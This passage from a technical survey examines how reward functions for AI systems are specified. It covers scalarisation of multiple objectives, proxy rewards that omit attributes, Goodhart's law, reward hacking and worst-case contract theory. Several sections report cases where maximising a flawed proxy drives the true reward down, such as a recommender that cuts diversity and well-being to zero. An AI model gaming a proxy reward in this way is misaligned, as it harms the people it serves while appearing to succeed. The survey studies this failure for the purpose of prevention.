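This helps with finding policies but not with using linear weights to choose among them. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that when policies may be random, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some linear weights, but the weights can still give little control over which one a system finds. With the budget of 10 hours, for example, every split is optimal at equal weights, while at any other weights the only optimal choice is to put all 10 hours into one option. Kubo and colleagues describe the same problem of ties and sudden switches, and prove that a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarisation avoids it because each set of weights has exactly one best outcome, which changes gradually as the weights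 change.

In the tutoring example, ordinary Chebyshev scalarisation with (10, 10) as the ideal point and weights of 0.51 and 0.49 gives 5.1 hours of maths and 4.9 of reading. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it gives 7 and 3. These are sensible compromises if returns diminish, but a corner solution is a mistake only if the true reward is curved. If the mining company sells everything at market prices of 0.7 and 0.3, its utility is linear. Specialising would then earn 7, while a compromise of (7, 3) would earn 5.8, or 17% less.

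### The utility of the average and the average utility

The coin flip gives the mining company an average of (5, 5), but it never actually yields 5 of each mineral. Whether this matters depends on what the owner cares about, and there are two criteria:

- **Scalarised expected returns**, or the utility of the average: u(E[Σ γᵗ rₜ])
- **Expected scalarised returns**, or the average utility: E[u(Σ γᵗ rₜ)]

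Here rₜ is the vector of rewards at step t. With u = √a + √b, the criteria disagree about the mine:

| Policy | Average yield | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first site | (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Coin flip between the specialised sites | (5, 5) | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Always the mixed site | (4, 4) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

If the company repeats the choice many times and clients care only about long-run supply, the coin flip is best. If it chooses once, or if each delivery has to satisfy the clients, the mixed site is best. The two criteria, the utility of the average and the average utility, always agree when utility is linear. When utility is concave, which means returns diminish, the average utility can never exceed the utility of the average.

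*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses a commuter to illustrate the choice between the utility of the average outcome and the average utility. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the utility of the average is appropriate. If the employer fines the commuter for every late arrival, each journey counts separately, so the average utility is appropriate. The average utility is also appropriate for a patient who will have a treatment only once. The guide adds that randomising is sometimes unacceptable whatever the averages are, for instance if a reservoir's control policy had some chance of opening the gates and draining all the water.

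The result about mixtures therefore holds only for the utility of the average outcome. When the goal is instead to maximise average utility, the coin flip is worth no more than the better of the sites it mixes, and a designer who keeps only a convex coverage set has discarded the mixed site. The mixture of long and curt answers in the apprenticeship example has the same problem, since no user receives a balanced answer.

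One person's choice can reverse depending on whether utility is calculated before or after averaging. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the utility x₁² + x₂². The first lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery has the higher utility of the average result (18 against 12.02), but the second has the higher average utility (19.4 against 19) because this utility has increasing returns, which favours a small chance of a very high result. The paper concludes that when the utility is unknown and each run matters separately, a system has to track the whole distribution of results for each policy, since the averages aren't enough to rule policies out.

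*AETDICE* (2026) notes that designers who use the utility of the average typically choose a concave function to promote balance, but other curves can promote imbalance. In the earlier toxic-exposure example, Mertens and colleagues gave each employee an S-shaped utility that falls steeply around a monthly dose of 400 and then flattens. When they maximised the average of each month's utility, the system rotated the tasks and kept all three employees near 400. When they maximised the utility of the long-run average, it protected two employees and overexposed the least experienced one, because further doses barely lower utility once someone is far past the threshold. They used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, which may explain part of the difference, and did only three training runs for each.

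A curved utility of totals also makes the task harder to learn, because the best action depends on what the system has already accumulated. Standard algorithms don't account for this unless the designer adds the running totals to the state. Roijers and colleagues consider a system whose utility is the smaller of its two totals and which must choose between adding (4, 4) and adding (0, 5). If it has (3, 3) so far, adding (4, 4) is better, because the smaller total becomes 7 instead of 3. If it has (5, 0), adding (0, 5) is better, because the smaller total becomes 5 instead of 4.

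If the state includes the totals, a per-step reward can express the average utility, but not a curved utility of the average. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* considers rules that rank policies by combining several objectives' expected totals. It proves that if a single reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies in the same order as such a rule, then a weighted sum of the objectives also produces that order. This is true no matter how much the state includes or how flexible the reward model is. A neural network that scores each step therefore cannot reproduce a preference for balanced averages, so the designer has to apply the curve to the averages.

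## Rewards that omit an attribute or include a wrong one

The tutoring system needed only a curved formula over the same two subjects. But a more flexible formula can't make up for a missing attribute, and it doesn't help if the data lead it to reward something people want only as a means to something else.

### Leaving an attribute out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content recommendation service. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers' proxy reward includes only revenue and engagement quality.

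Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and the proxy is revenue plus engagement. As the system raises the proxy, it passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

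The true reward rises to a maximum and then falls below its starting value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the gains eventually turned into losses no matter which two attributes the proxy included.

The proxy's shape does not cause the drop in true reward, since the proxy and the true reward are both plain sums with the right weights. Maximizing any other formula that always rises with revenue and engagement, including a neural network, would also push diversity and well-being to zero. The formula's shape would affect only how the system splits resources between revenue and engagement. An even split gives a true reward of 14.1, and putting everything into one of them gives 10, so every such proxy ends below the starting value of 16.

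The general model allows any number of attributes, and the proxy omits some of them. The true reward rises with every attribute, the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and both are continuous. A state of the world s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower limit. The system moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value.

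Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit in that state. Otherwise the system could increase the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

The gains from this might outweigh the losses, so the second theorem adds a compactness condition. For every level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a true reward of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when maximising any continuous, increasing, incomplete proxy can push the true reward below any level, provided that an omitted attribute's lower limit is low enough.

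Neth's example in *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how the lower limit on an omitted attribute matters. The attributes are happiness (x) and beauty (y), the true reward is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the system ends with x = 4.25 and a true reward of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises by only another 0.07, but the true reward drops to −5.68. Even lower limits would reduce the true reward further. The recommendation example can't produce unlimited losses because its constraint uses squares, which are positive, so negative diversity would use up resources instead of freeing them.

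### Which assumptions cause the harm

The compactness condition fails if the attributes trade off at a constant rate that favours the proxy. Neth gives an example with the constraint x + y ≤ 5, a true reward of x + 2y and a proxy of y. The system can trade each unit of x for a unit of y, which contributes twice as much to the true reward, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true reward.

The trade causes harm only if it gets worse as it continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the slope of the true reward in that attribute divided by the slope of the cost, or roughly the true reward gained per unit of resources. If the true reward and the cost are both additive, compactness holds when each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows and the slopes of the cost stay above some positive minimum. Either diminishing returns or rising costs can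 make a sensitivity fall. In the recommendation example, the true reward is linear and only the constraint is curved.

The proofs also assume that the proxy never stops rising. If the service's proxy gave no credit for revenue or engagement above 5, the system would gain nothing by going past the best state in the table. Changing the proxy's shape can therefore limit the damage from omitting an attribute. But to set the cap at 5, the designers would have to know how revenue trades off against the attributes they can't measure.

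Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. It doesn't guarantee any harm when the lower limits are high. In the happiness example with beauty limited to 0 or more, a world that starts at (3, 3) falls from 6 to 4.25, but one that starts at (2, 2) rises from 4 to 4.25. The condition also excludes every true reward that has a worst possible value. Passing x + y through a logistic curve, which keeps it between 0 and 1, violates compactness even though it leaves the ranking of states, and so the harm, unchanged. Neth proposes two alternatives:

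- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximises the true reward, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower limit. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its lower limit now, and every feasible state that puts it at that limit is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

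These are easier to judge in a real case because they depend only on how states compare, not on what happens infinitely far away. But Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. The recommendation service could cut diversity alone to zero and still reach a true reward of 17.3, above the starting value of 16, so Actual Balance fails. Maximising the proxy still does harm, however, because it cuts well-being to zero too. Requiring only that states with all the omitted attributes at their limits are worse than the present one would be enough.

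Neth also compares the loss from using a proxy with the cost of finding and maximising the true reward. In the recommendation example, the proxy's final state has a true reward 5.9 below that of the best state, so measuring all four attributes is worthwhile if it costs less than 5.9.

### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to keep updating the proxy. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a system could ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial increase in the proxy before anyone reacted. They therefore assume the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the included ones. Under this assumption, if the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, a small enough increase in the proxy always increases the true reward.

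In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to start with their proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop using the proxy, but they mistakenly continue.

The guarantee covers only improvement. To reach the optimum, the designer must at each stage pick the most and least sensitive attributes, let the system trade one against the other, and hold everything else fixed.

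Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on the true reward, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the true reward is rising or falling, but that can be hard to tell when harm is delayed or has other causes. The system must also allow people to switch it off.

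### Rewarding a means as an end

Someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for health reasons. A reward model fitted to that choice may reward eating vegetables for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful this kind of error can be.

Their example has a starting state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and a goal with a reward of M. Each attempt to leave the starting state succeeds with a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, the system can stay or move to the goal, which leads back to the start. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01, and the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's.

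| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the step | −1 | 5 |

A system that maximises the proxy stays at the step forever and gets an average true reward of −1, the lowest any policy can get. A much smaller error would have the same effect, because the proxy reward for the step only has to exceed 0.99, which is less than 1% of the goal's reward.

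Yet this proxy predicts the true reward almost perfectly, with a correlation of .998 over the states that a system visits when it always moves on. The flat maximum described earlier makes small errors in weights harmless for prediction if the weights have the right signs. Here the sign is wrong, but the problem would remain if it were right. If the step were really worth 0.5, maximising the same proxy would still cut the average true reward from 0.99 to 0.5. An error at the step matters little for prediction because the step is rare, but a system that maximises the proxy controls how often the step occurs.

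Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that make it so sensitive. The system can't return often to high-reward states, and it can easily repeat a low-reward state that leads to a high-reward one.

They also show how fitting a reward to human comparisons can produce the error. Suppose people judge a short piece of behaviour by the reward earned during it plus the reward they expect to follow, while the fitting method assumes they consider only the reward earned during it. If each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the fitted reward equals the expected future reward plus a constant. This happens even with unlimited data and a separate, freely fitted reward for every state, the most flexible form possible. The mistake is in the assumption about how reward determines people's choices, so the designer has to correct that assumption.

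The proof of severe loss covers only the three-state example. Evidence from other settings is more limited but also suggests that the loss can be severe. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. A system that Ibarz and others trained on a reward learned from human feedback stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

### The angle between proxy and true reward

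If correlation is a poor guide to what happens under maximisation, a designer needs another measure of error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses an angle. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

A reward function can be treated as a vector with one number for each action in each situation. The difference between the proxy and the true reward can then be measured as the angle between their vectors, after removing from each the part that adds the same amount to every policy's total. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

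The angle helps explain why the true reward can rise and then fall. Expected total reward is linear in visit counts, and the possible counts form a solid with flat faces. A system that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy also raises the true reward as long as the angle is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward. A smaller angle makes a drop less likely, but the risk also depends on the faces.

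In the three-state example, the true reward and the proxy are only about 3 degrees apart when the angle is measured using the share of time spent in each state instead of visit counts. But because the system can rarely reach the goal, the set of possible policies is very flat, and this small angle is enough to make the best policy under one reward the worst under the other.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often true reward rises and then falls in several kinds of small simulated environment, including grids and random networks of states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and made proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Random rewards are not much like designers' mistakes, so this figure is a poor guide to how common the problem is in practice, but it does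 show that an imperfect proxy does not always cause a fall.

They also derive a stopping rule for training. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop once the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in visit counts drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. Training further would reduce some possible true reward within that angle of the proxy.

In the three-state example, suppose the system's initial policy is to wait in the starting state. Moving towards the best policy gains about 43 units of proxy per unit of distance, and moving from there to the worst policy gains 2.85. With θ at 3.04 degrees, just above the actual angle, the threshold is 4.2, so training stops at the best policy. If the designer wrongly believes that the angle is at most 2 degrees, the threshold is 2.78 and training continues to the worst policy.

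In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops before any true reward within the angle could fall, when most of them would have kept rising. Finding θ is a bigger difficulty, because an omitted attribute may make no difference in the situations the designer has tested and a large one elsewhere. Agreement on past behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the angle is small.

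### Rare, very large errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how often a proxy makes very large errors and what happens when a system keeps only the options with the highest proxy scores. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and in most of their results they assume that the error is independent of the true reward.

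Whether harder selection on a flawed reward keeps raising the true reward depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed, the true reward keeps rising. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, it rises and then levels off. If the errors instead follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, the true reward rises, then falls and ends up no better than with no selection, because very high scores by then almost always come from very large errors rather than very good options.

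El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. This threshold is about half the options when the correlation is .9, and 14% when it is .99. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of .99995.

They also simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the true reward had a correlation of .8. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true reward of 986, while the highest true reward of any setting was 56,539. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence.

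*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies training that penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. It proves that relaxing the penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the true reward is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no better than the original model. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open-source reward models for language models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the errors are light-tailed too.

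*When is Goodhart catastrophic* acknowledges that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, which is a serious limitation. In the recommendation example, the error is minus the sum of diversity and well-being, so it always lies between −14.1 and 0. A bounded error cannot have a heavy tail, but maximising the proxy still does harm because the system raises the proxy by cutting the attributes the proxy omits. The paper distinguishes this diversion of resources from its own question, whether things can go wrong even when the error and the true reward are independent.

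Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. When the two are jointly normal and the true reward varies more than the error, maximising the proxy still raises the true reward without limit. They also construct a case in which large errors tend to come with low true rewards. In that case, maximising the proxy drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail is not enough to show that a proxy is safe.

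### Is harm inevitable?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the broadest recent argument that a fixed proxy reward is unsafe when a highly capable system maximises it in a complex environment. They consider a reward that depends only on outcomes, and a system capable enough to find the policy that maximises it. They prove that the result can be safe only if the proxy contains a minimum amount of information about the true reward. This minimum grows roughly with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the proxy must identify before one of them is likely to be achievable. They argue that in a complex environment this is far more information than anyone could supply.

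The proof assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, whereas choosing a functional form assumes that it does. If the true reward is a weighted sum of 64 known features, 64 weights determine the reward of every outcome, however many there are. The paper extends the theorem to known groups of outcomes, with equal rewards within each group, but still assumes that the groups are independent of one another. The argument is therefore strongest where nobody knows a form that generalises correctly, and weaker where there is good evidence for one.

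The paper also notes that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, and that designers can usually fix a failure once they have seen it. But it warns that a complex environment allows too many possible failures for designers to rule them all out in advance.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by how they affect a system that learns gradually. One harmful kind is a middling reward for a bad answer that the model already gives more often than the best one. Training can then stall around the bad answer for a while, even if the proxy still gives the best answer the highest reward.

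Limited optimisation can be useful even with a poor proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under a mild condition, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit will improve on the starting point if it is optimised to the right degree. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or that degree of optimisation.

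## Worst-case arguments for linear incentives

The strongest formal case that linear incentives are robust comes from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay people whose effort an employer cannot observe. This resembles training against a reward model, because a principal chooses a rule that sets pay based on results, and an agent then does whatever pays best.

### Sharing output with an agent

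*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a principal who observes only the agent's output, y, and pays w(y). Each action available to the agent has a cost and a probability distribution over output. The principal knows some of these actions, but the agent may have others. The agent picks the action with the highest expected pay minus cost. The principal judges each contract by its guarantee, the lowest expected profit it could yield across all possible sets of unknown actions.

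Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear contract, w(y) = αy. The main premises are:

- the principal and the agent both care only about expected money
- pay is never negative
- actions never have negative costs, so the agent gains nothing from an action except pay
- at least one known action produces more than it costs
- a hidden action could have any distribution of output

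Suppose the agent has one known action, which produces 100 on average and costs 25. If the agent receives half the output, this action leaves it 50 − 25 = 25 on average. The agent will take a hidden action only if that action leaves it at least as much, so its expected pay must be at least 25. The hidden action must then produce at least 50 on average, and the principal keeps at least 25 of that.

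For a general share α, the known action leaves the agent 100α − 25, and the principal keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit of pay. The guarantee is the product of the two:

| Agent's share | Profit if there are no hidden actions | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 16.7 |

The best share is the square root of the ratio of cost to expected output, here √(25/100) = 0.5. A principal who assumed a linear contract for convenience and fitted the share to the known action would choose 0.25, which guarantees her nothing. Carroll warns that the theorem doesn't justify this common practice.

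A bonus is an example of how other shapes can fail. Suppose output can be 0, 50 or 150, and the known action produces 50 or 150 with equal probability. A bonus of 100 for an output of 150 gives the agent the same expected pay as the half share. But the agent would do slightly better with a free hidden action that produces 150 just over a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The principal would then earn only about 12.5, and no bonus of any other size guarantees the principal more than 13.4.

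Carroll's proof replaces any such contract with a straight line. Here the line pays two-thirds of output, from nothing at zero output to 100 at an output of 150. It never pays less than the bonus, so the agent is assured at least as much as before (41.7 instead of 25). The principal keeps half as much as the agent is paid, so the principal's guarantee rises to 20.8. The same construction works for any contract that guarantees a profit. If the line starts above zero, removing that fixed payment saves the principal money without changing what the agent does.

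The principal can do better by randomising. Carroll shows that no single set of hidden actions is the worst case for every contract. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that drawing at random among linear contracts gives a strictly better guarantee than the best single linear contract whenever that contract pays the agent a positive share. A fixed linear rule is therefore optimal in this model only among rules that don't randomise.

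### Known averages, unknown noise

In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) instead assume that the principal knows every action's cost and expected output, but not how output varies around that average. A linear contract again gives the principal the best worst-case payoff.

Expected pay under a linear contract depends only on expected output, so if each action's average output is fixed, the agent's choice and the principal's profit are the same for every distribution. Under a nonlinear contract, they can change with the distribution. If every action produces either zero or the maximum output, only the payments at those two extremes matter, and a straight line between them would have the same effect. The nonlinear contract's worst-case profit is therefore no higher than the profit the straight line guarantees.

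*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example that shows both a drawback and a benefit of linear contracts. Output can be 0, 1 or 7. The agent can do nothing, work at a cost of 1, or work harder at a cost of 2. Working produces 1 or 7 with equal probability, and working harder produces 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The best linear contract earns the principal 3 on average, while a contract that pays the agent 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise earns the principal 3.5.

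Now suppose the principal knows only that the two kinds of work produce 4 and 6 on average. The easier work might produce 7 with probability 4/7 and otherwise nothing. Under the 3.5 contract, the agent would then prefer the easier work, and the principal would earn 2.29. Under the linear contract, the principal would still earn 3.

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove that when the principal does know the distributions, the optimal contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one, where n is the number of possible actions.

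*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends the result to several tasks, which makes the setting more like that of a reward model. The agent divides effort among the tasks, and each task produces a noisy signal. The principal pays according to the signals and knows their averages for every allocation of effort, but not their distributions. For any contract, paying some weighted sum of the signals gives the principal at least as good a worst case. This holds even if the principal's benefit from effort isn't linear.

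Several signals have no single pair of extremes to join with a line, so Zuo computes the highest expected pay that each allocation of effort could earn under any distribution with the right averages, and takes the allocation where this exceeds the agent's cost by the most. A flat surface that touches the pay schedule from above defines a new contract, under which the agent chooses that same allocation. The new contract leads to the same effort and expected pay under every possible distribution of signals. Because the old contract also gives that result under one of these distributions, its worst case can be no better.

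Zuo assumes that the agent's costs curve upwards, which allows a linear reward to produce a compromise. In the tutoring example, which has no such costs, linear weights put all 10 hours into one subject. If the tutoring system's cost for a hours of maths and b hours of reading were (a² + b²)/2, a reward of 5a + 5b would lead it to choose 5 hours of each. With weights of 5.1 and 4.9, it would choose 5.1 and 4.9 hours. But Zuo's theorem deals with unknown noise, not unknown preferences. To pick weights that lead to the right compromise, the principal must already know how valuable each allocation is.

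### From contracts to reward models

Carroll's contract is linear in output, which the principal observes and values for its own sake. A reward model instead uses features as proxies for a payoff that nobody observes. If the true reward is treated as the output, Carroll's theorem supports rewarding the system in proportion to the true reward, but it does not establish whether the true reward is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and brevity.

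In one of Carroll's extensions, the principal and the agent have known, curved utilities for money, and the best contract makes the relation between their utilities linear, rather than the relation between sums of money. In another, the principal observes several variables and knows a minimum cost for producing any given averages of them. The best contract is then a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, which has the same form as a linear reward model. One of the variables must be output itself, but others can be curved functions of output. In Carroll's example, the minimum cost depends on how much output varies, and the best contract is quadratic in output.

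The trade-off in the theorem also disappears in training, because a principal pays the agent out of the output, whereas a designer gives up nothing by assigning reward. If the designer could observe the true reward, and reward were all the system optimized for, then giving it the full true reward would be best whatever actions were available to it. The main difficulty is finding out what the true reward is.

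One part of Carroll's argument does carry over, and it doesn't require a linear reward model. Suppose that for every outcome the system could bring about,

true reward ≥ κ + λ × modelled reward,

where κ and λ are constants and λ is positive. If some available policy has an expected modelled reward of v, a system that maximises the model will score at least v, so its expected true reward is at least κ + λv. This holds even if the system discovers actions nobody thought of, as long as the inequality covers their outcomes.

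The guarantee may still be too weak to be useful. In the recommendation example, the true reward is never less than the proxy as long as diversity and well-being, which the proxy omits, can't fall below zero. Maximising the proxy therefore guarantees a true reward of at least 14.1, but the service started at 16. If the omitted attributes have no lower limit, there may be no such inequality. Carroll similarly warns that the contract model is unsuitable when an agent might gain a great deal from harmful actions, such as stealing the output.

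The results about known averages support the narrower claim that weighted sums cope well with noisy measurements. Suppose a judge rates an answer's accuracy and brevity, both truly 0.6, and each rating is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The average of the two ratings has an expected value of 0.6 however the errors are related. The product should be 0.36, but its expected value is 0.40 if the errors always go in the same direction and 0.32 if they always go in opposite directions. The average's insensitivity to how errors are related is an advantage when the true reward is linear, but when users care about the product, a weighted sum gives a stable estimate of the wrong quantity.

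The advantage also depends on ratings being right on average for every policy the system might adopt. Searching for high scores tends to break this condition because it favours overrated answers.

### Guarding against the worst utility

Contract theorists consider the worst case over an agent's actions or over noise. A designer who doesn't know what people want can instead consider the worst case over preferences, as Syed and Schapire do for unknown weights. Preference-robust optimisation extends this approach to utility functions of unknown shape. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015) start with every utility function that fits what the designer knows, such as a person's choices between particular gambles or a general property like risk aversion. They then choose the decision with the highest worst-case value across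 these functions, and show how to make the calculation tractable.

In the tutoring example, suppose the designer knows only that the value of a plan is u(a) + u(b), where u rises with constant or diminishing returns from u(0) = 0 to u(10) = 1. The least favourable u is a straight line, under which every way of dividing the 10 hours is worth 1. The worst case therefore gives no reason to prefer an even split, even though no other split does better under any permitted u.

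A single answer from the pupil can change this, without the designer having to specify a formula for u. If the pupil prefers 5 hours of a subject for certain to a 60% chance of 10 hours and a 40% chance of none, u(5) must be at least 0.6. The least favourable u is now two line segments that meet at 5 hours. A plan with a hours of one subject, where a is between 5 and 10, is worth at least 1.4 − 0.04a. That is 1.2 for an even split and 1 for putting every hour into one subject, so the even split is now the unique best choice.

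The guarantee holds only if the true utility is in the permitted set. Suppose the designer assumes diminishing returns without asking, but the first few hours of a subject achieve little and u(5) is 0.3. An even split is then worth 0.6, although the designer's calculation guaranteed at least 1. Armbruster and Delage's method can handle S-shaped utilities like this one, but the designer has to know to include them. Permitting more shapes makes this mistake less likely, but it lowers the guarantee and can leave the designer with little basis for choosing.

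### The worst reward that fits a proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies worst-case choice to reinforcement learning. It starts with a proxy reward, a reference policy that already behaves acceptably, and an assumed correlation r between the proxy and the true reward in the situations the reference policy visits. The permitted set contains every reward function that has this correlation with the proxy.

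With rewards scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, a new policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²).

Here G is the new policy's average proxy reward, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy in how often it visits each situation. The method looks for the policy that maximizes this bound. If G is positive, the bound is positive only when D is less than G²/(1 − r²). With r = 0.5, a policy with G = 1 needs D below 1.33 for the bound to be positive. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy does anything the reference policy never does, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad those actions could be.

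Nothing so far requires a linear reward. But the permitted set contains some strange reward functions, and guarding against them can make a system too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version that allows only weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. This restriction rules out many implausible worst cases and makes it possible to identify which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

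They tested both versions in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, along with the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which maximises the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, the proxy uses speed where the true reward uses commute time. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits political cost. The reference policy scores 0 in every column:

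| Simulation and method | True reward | Worst case, any permitted reward | Worst case, linear in the proxy's features | Worst case, linear in the true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, penalty method | 16.91 | −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Traffic, general version | 12.70 | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic, linear version | 16.46 | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic, penalty method | −1.04 | −5,310,000 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
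| Pandemic, general version | 1.25 | −63 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic, linear version | 3.65 | −682,000 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Only the linear version has a worst case better than the reference policy, and only with the feature list it trained on. With the true reward's features, its worst case is negative in both simulations. The general version's worst case is negative with either feature list and hardly differs between them. It was also negative in all five environments that Liu and colleagues tried. The general version therefore limited the possible harm but never guaranteed an improvement.

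The linear version earned more true reward than the general one in both simulations, which suggests that the extra assumption usefully reduced its caution. However, the true rewards in these simulations are also weighted sums, so the experiment tests the effect of a wrong feature list but not of a wrong shape.

The results also depend heavily on r, which a designer cannot measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best worst case. In the traffic simulation, the general version beat the reference policy with r at 0.3 or 0.4, but did worse at 0.1, 0.2 and every value they tried from 0.5 to 0.8.

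The researchers chose linear rewards partly for convenience, since a neural-network reward would make the worst case much harder to compute. They left the linear version out of a blood-glucose simulation because they could not choose suitable features without medical knowledge. A designer who averages over candidate rewards, rather than preparing for the worst one, can include strange candidates without letting them determine the outcome, but still has to choose the candidates. In either case, a guarantee computed over linear rewards is not evidence that the true reward is linear, because the designer assumed linearity when choosing the candidates.

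## What choices reveal about a reward's shape

A designer could try to learn the reward's shape from people's choices instead of assuming one. How much the choices reveal depends on the type of data (rankings, choice frequencies or observed behaviour) and on the designer's assumptions about how rewards produce that data.

### What rankings leave open

If people always choose the answer with the higher reward, their choices reveal the order of the answers but not how far apart the rewards are. For example, when the reward is s = 0.5a + 0.5b, s² puts every pair of answers in the same order, and so does any other increasing function of s.

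Rankings can rule out a reward that is linear in length, for example if people rank a medium-length answer above both a longer and a shorter one. But no number of rankings can distinguish a reward of s from a reward of s².

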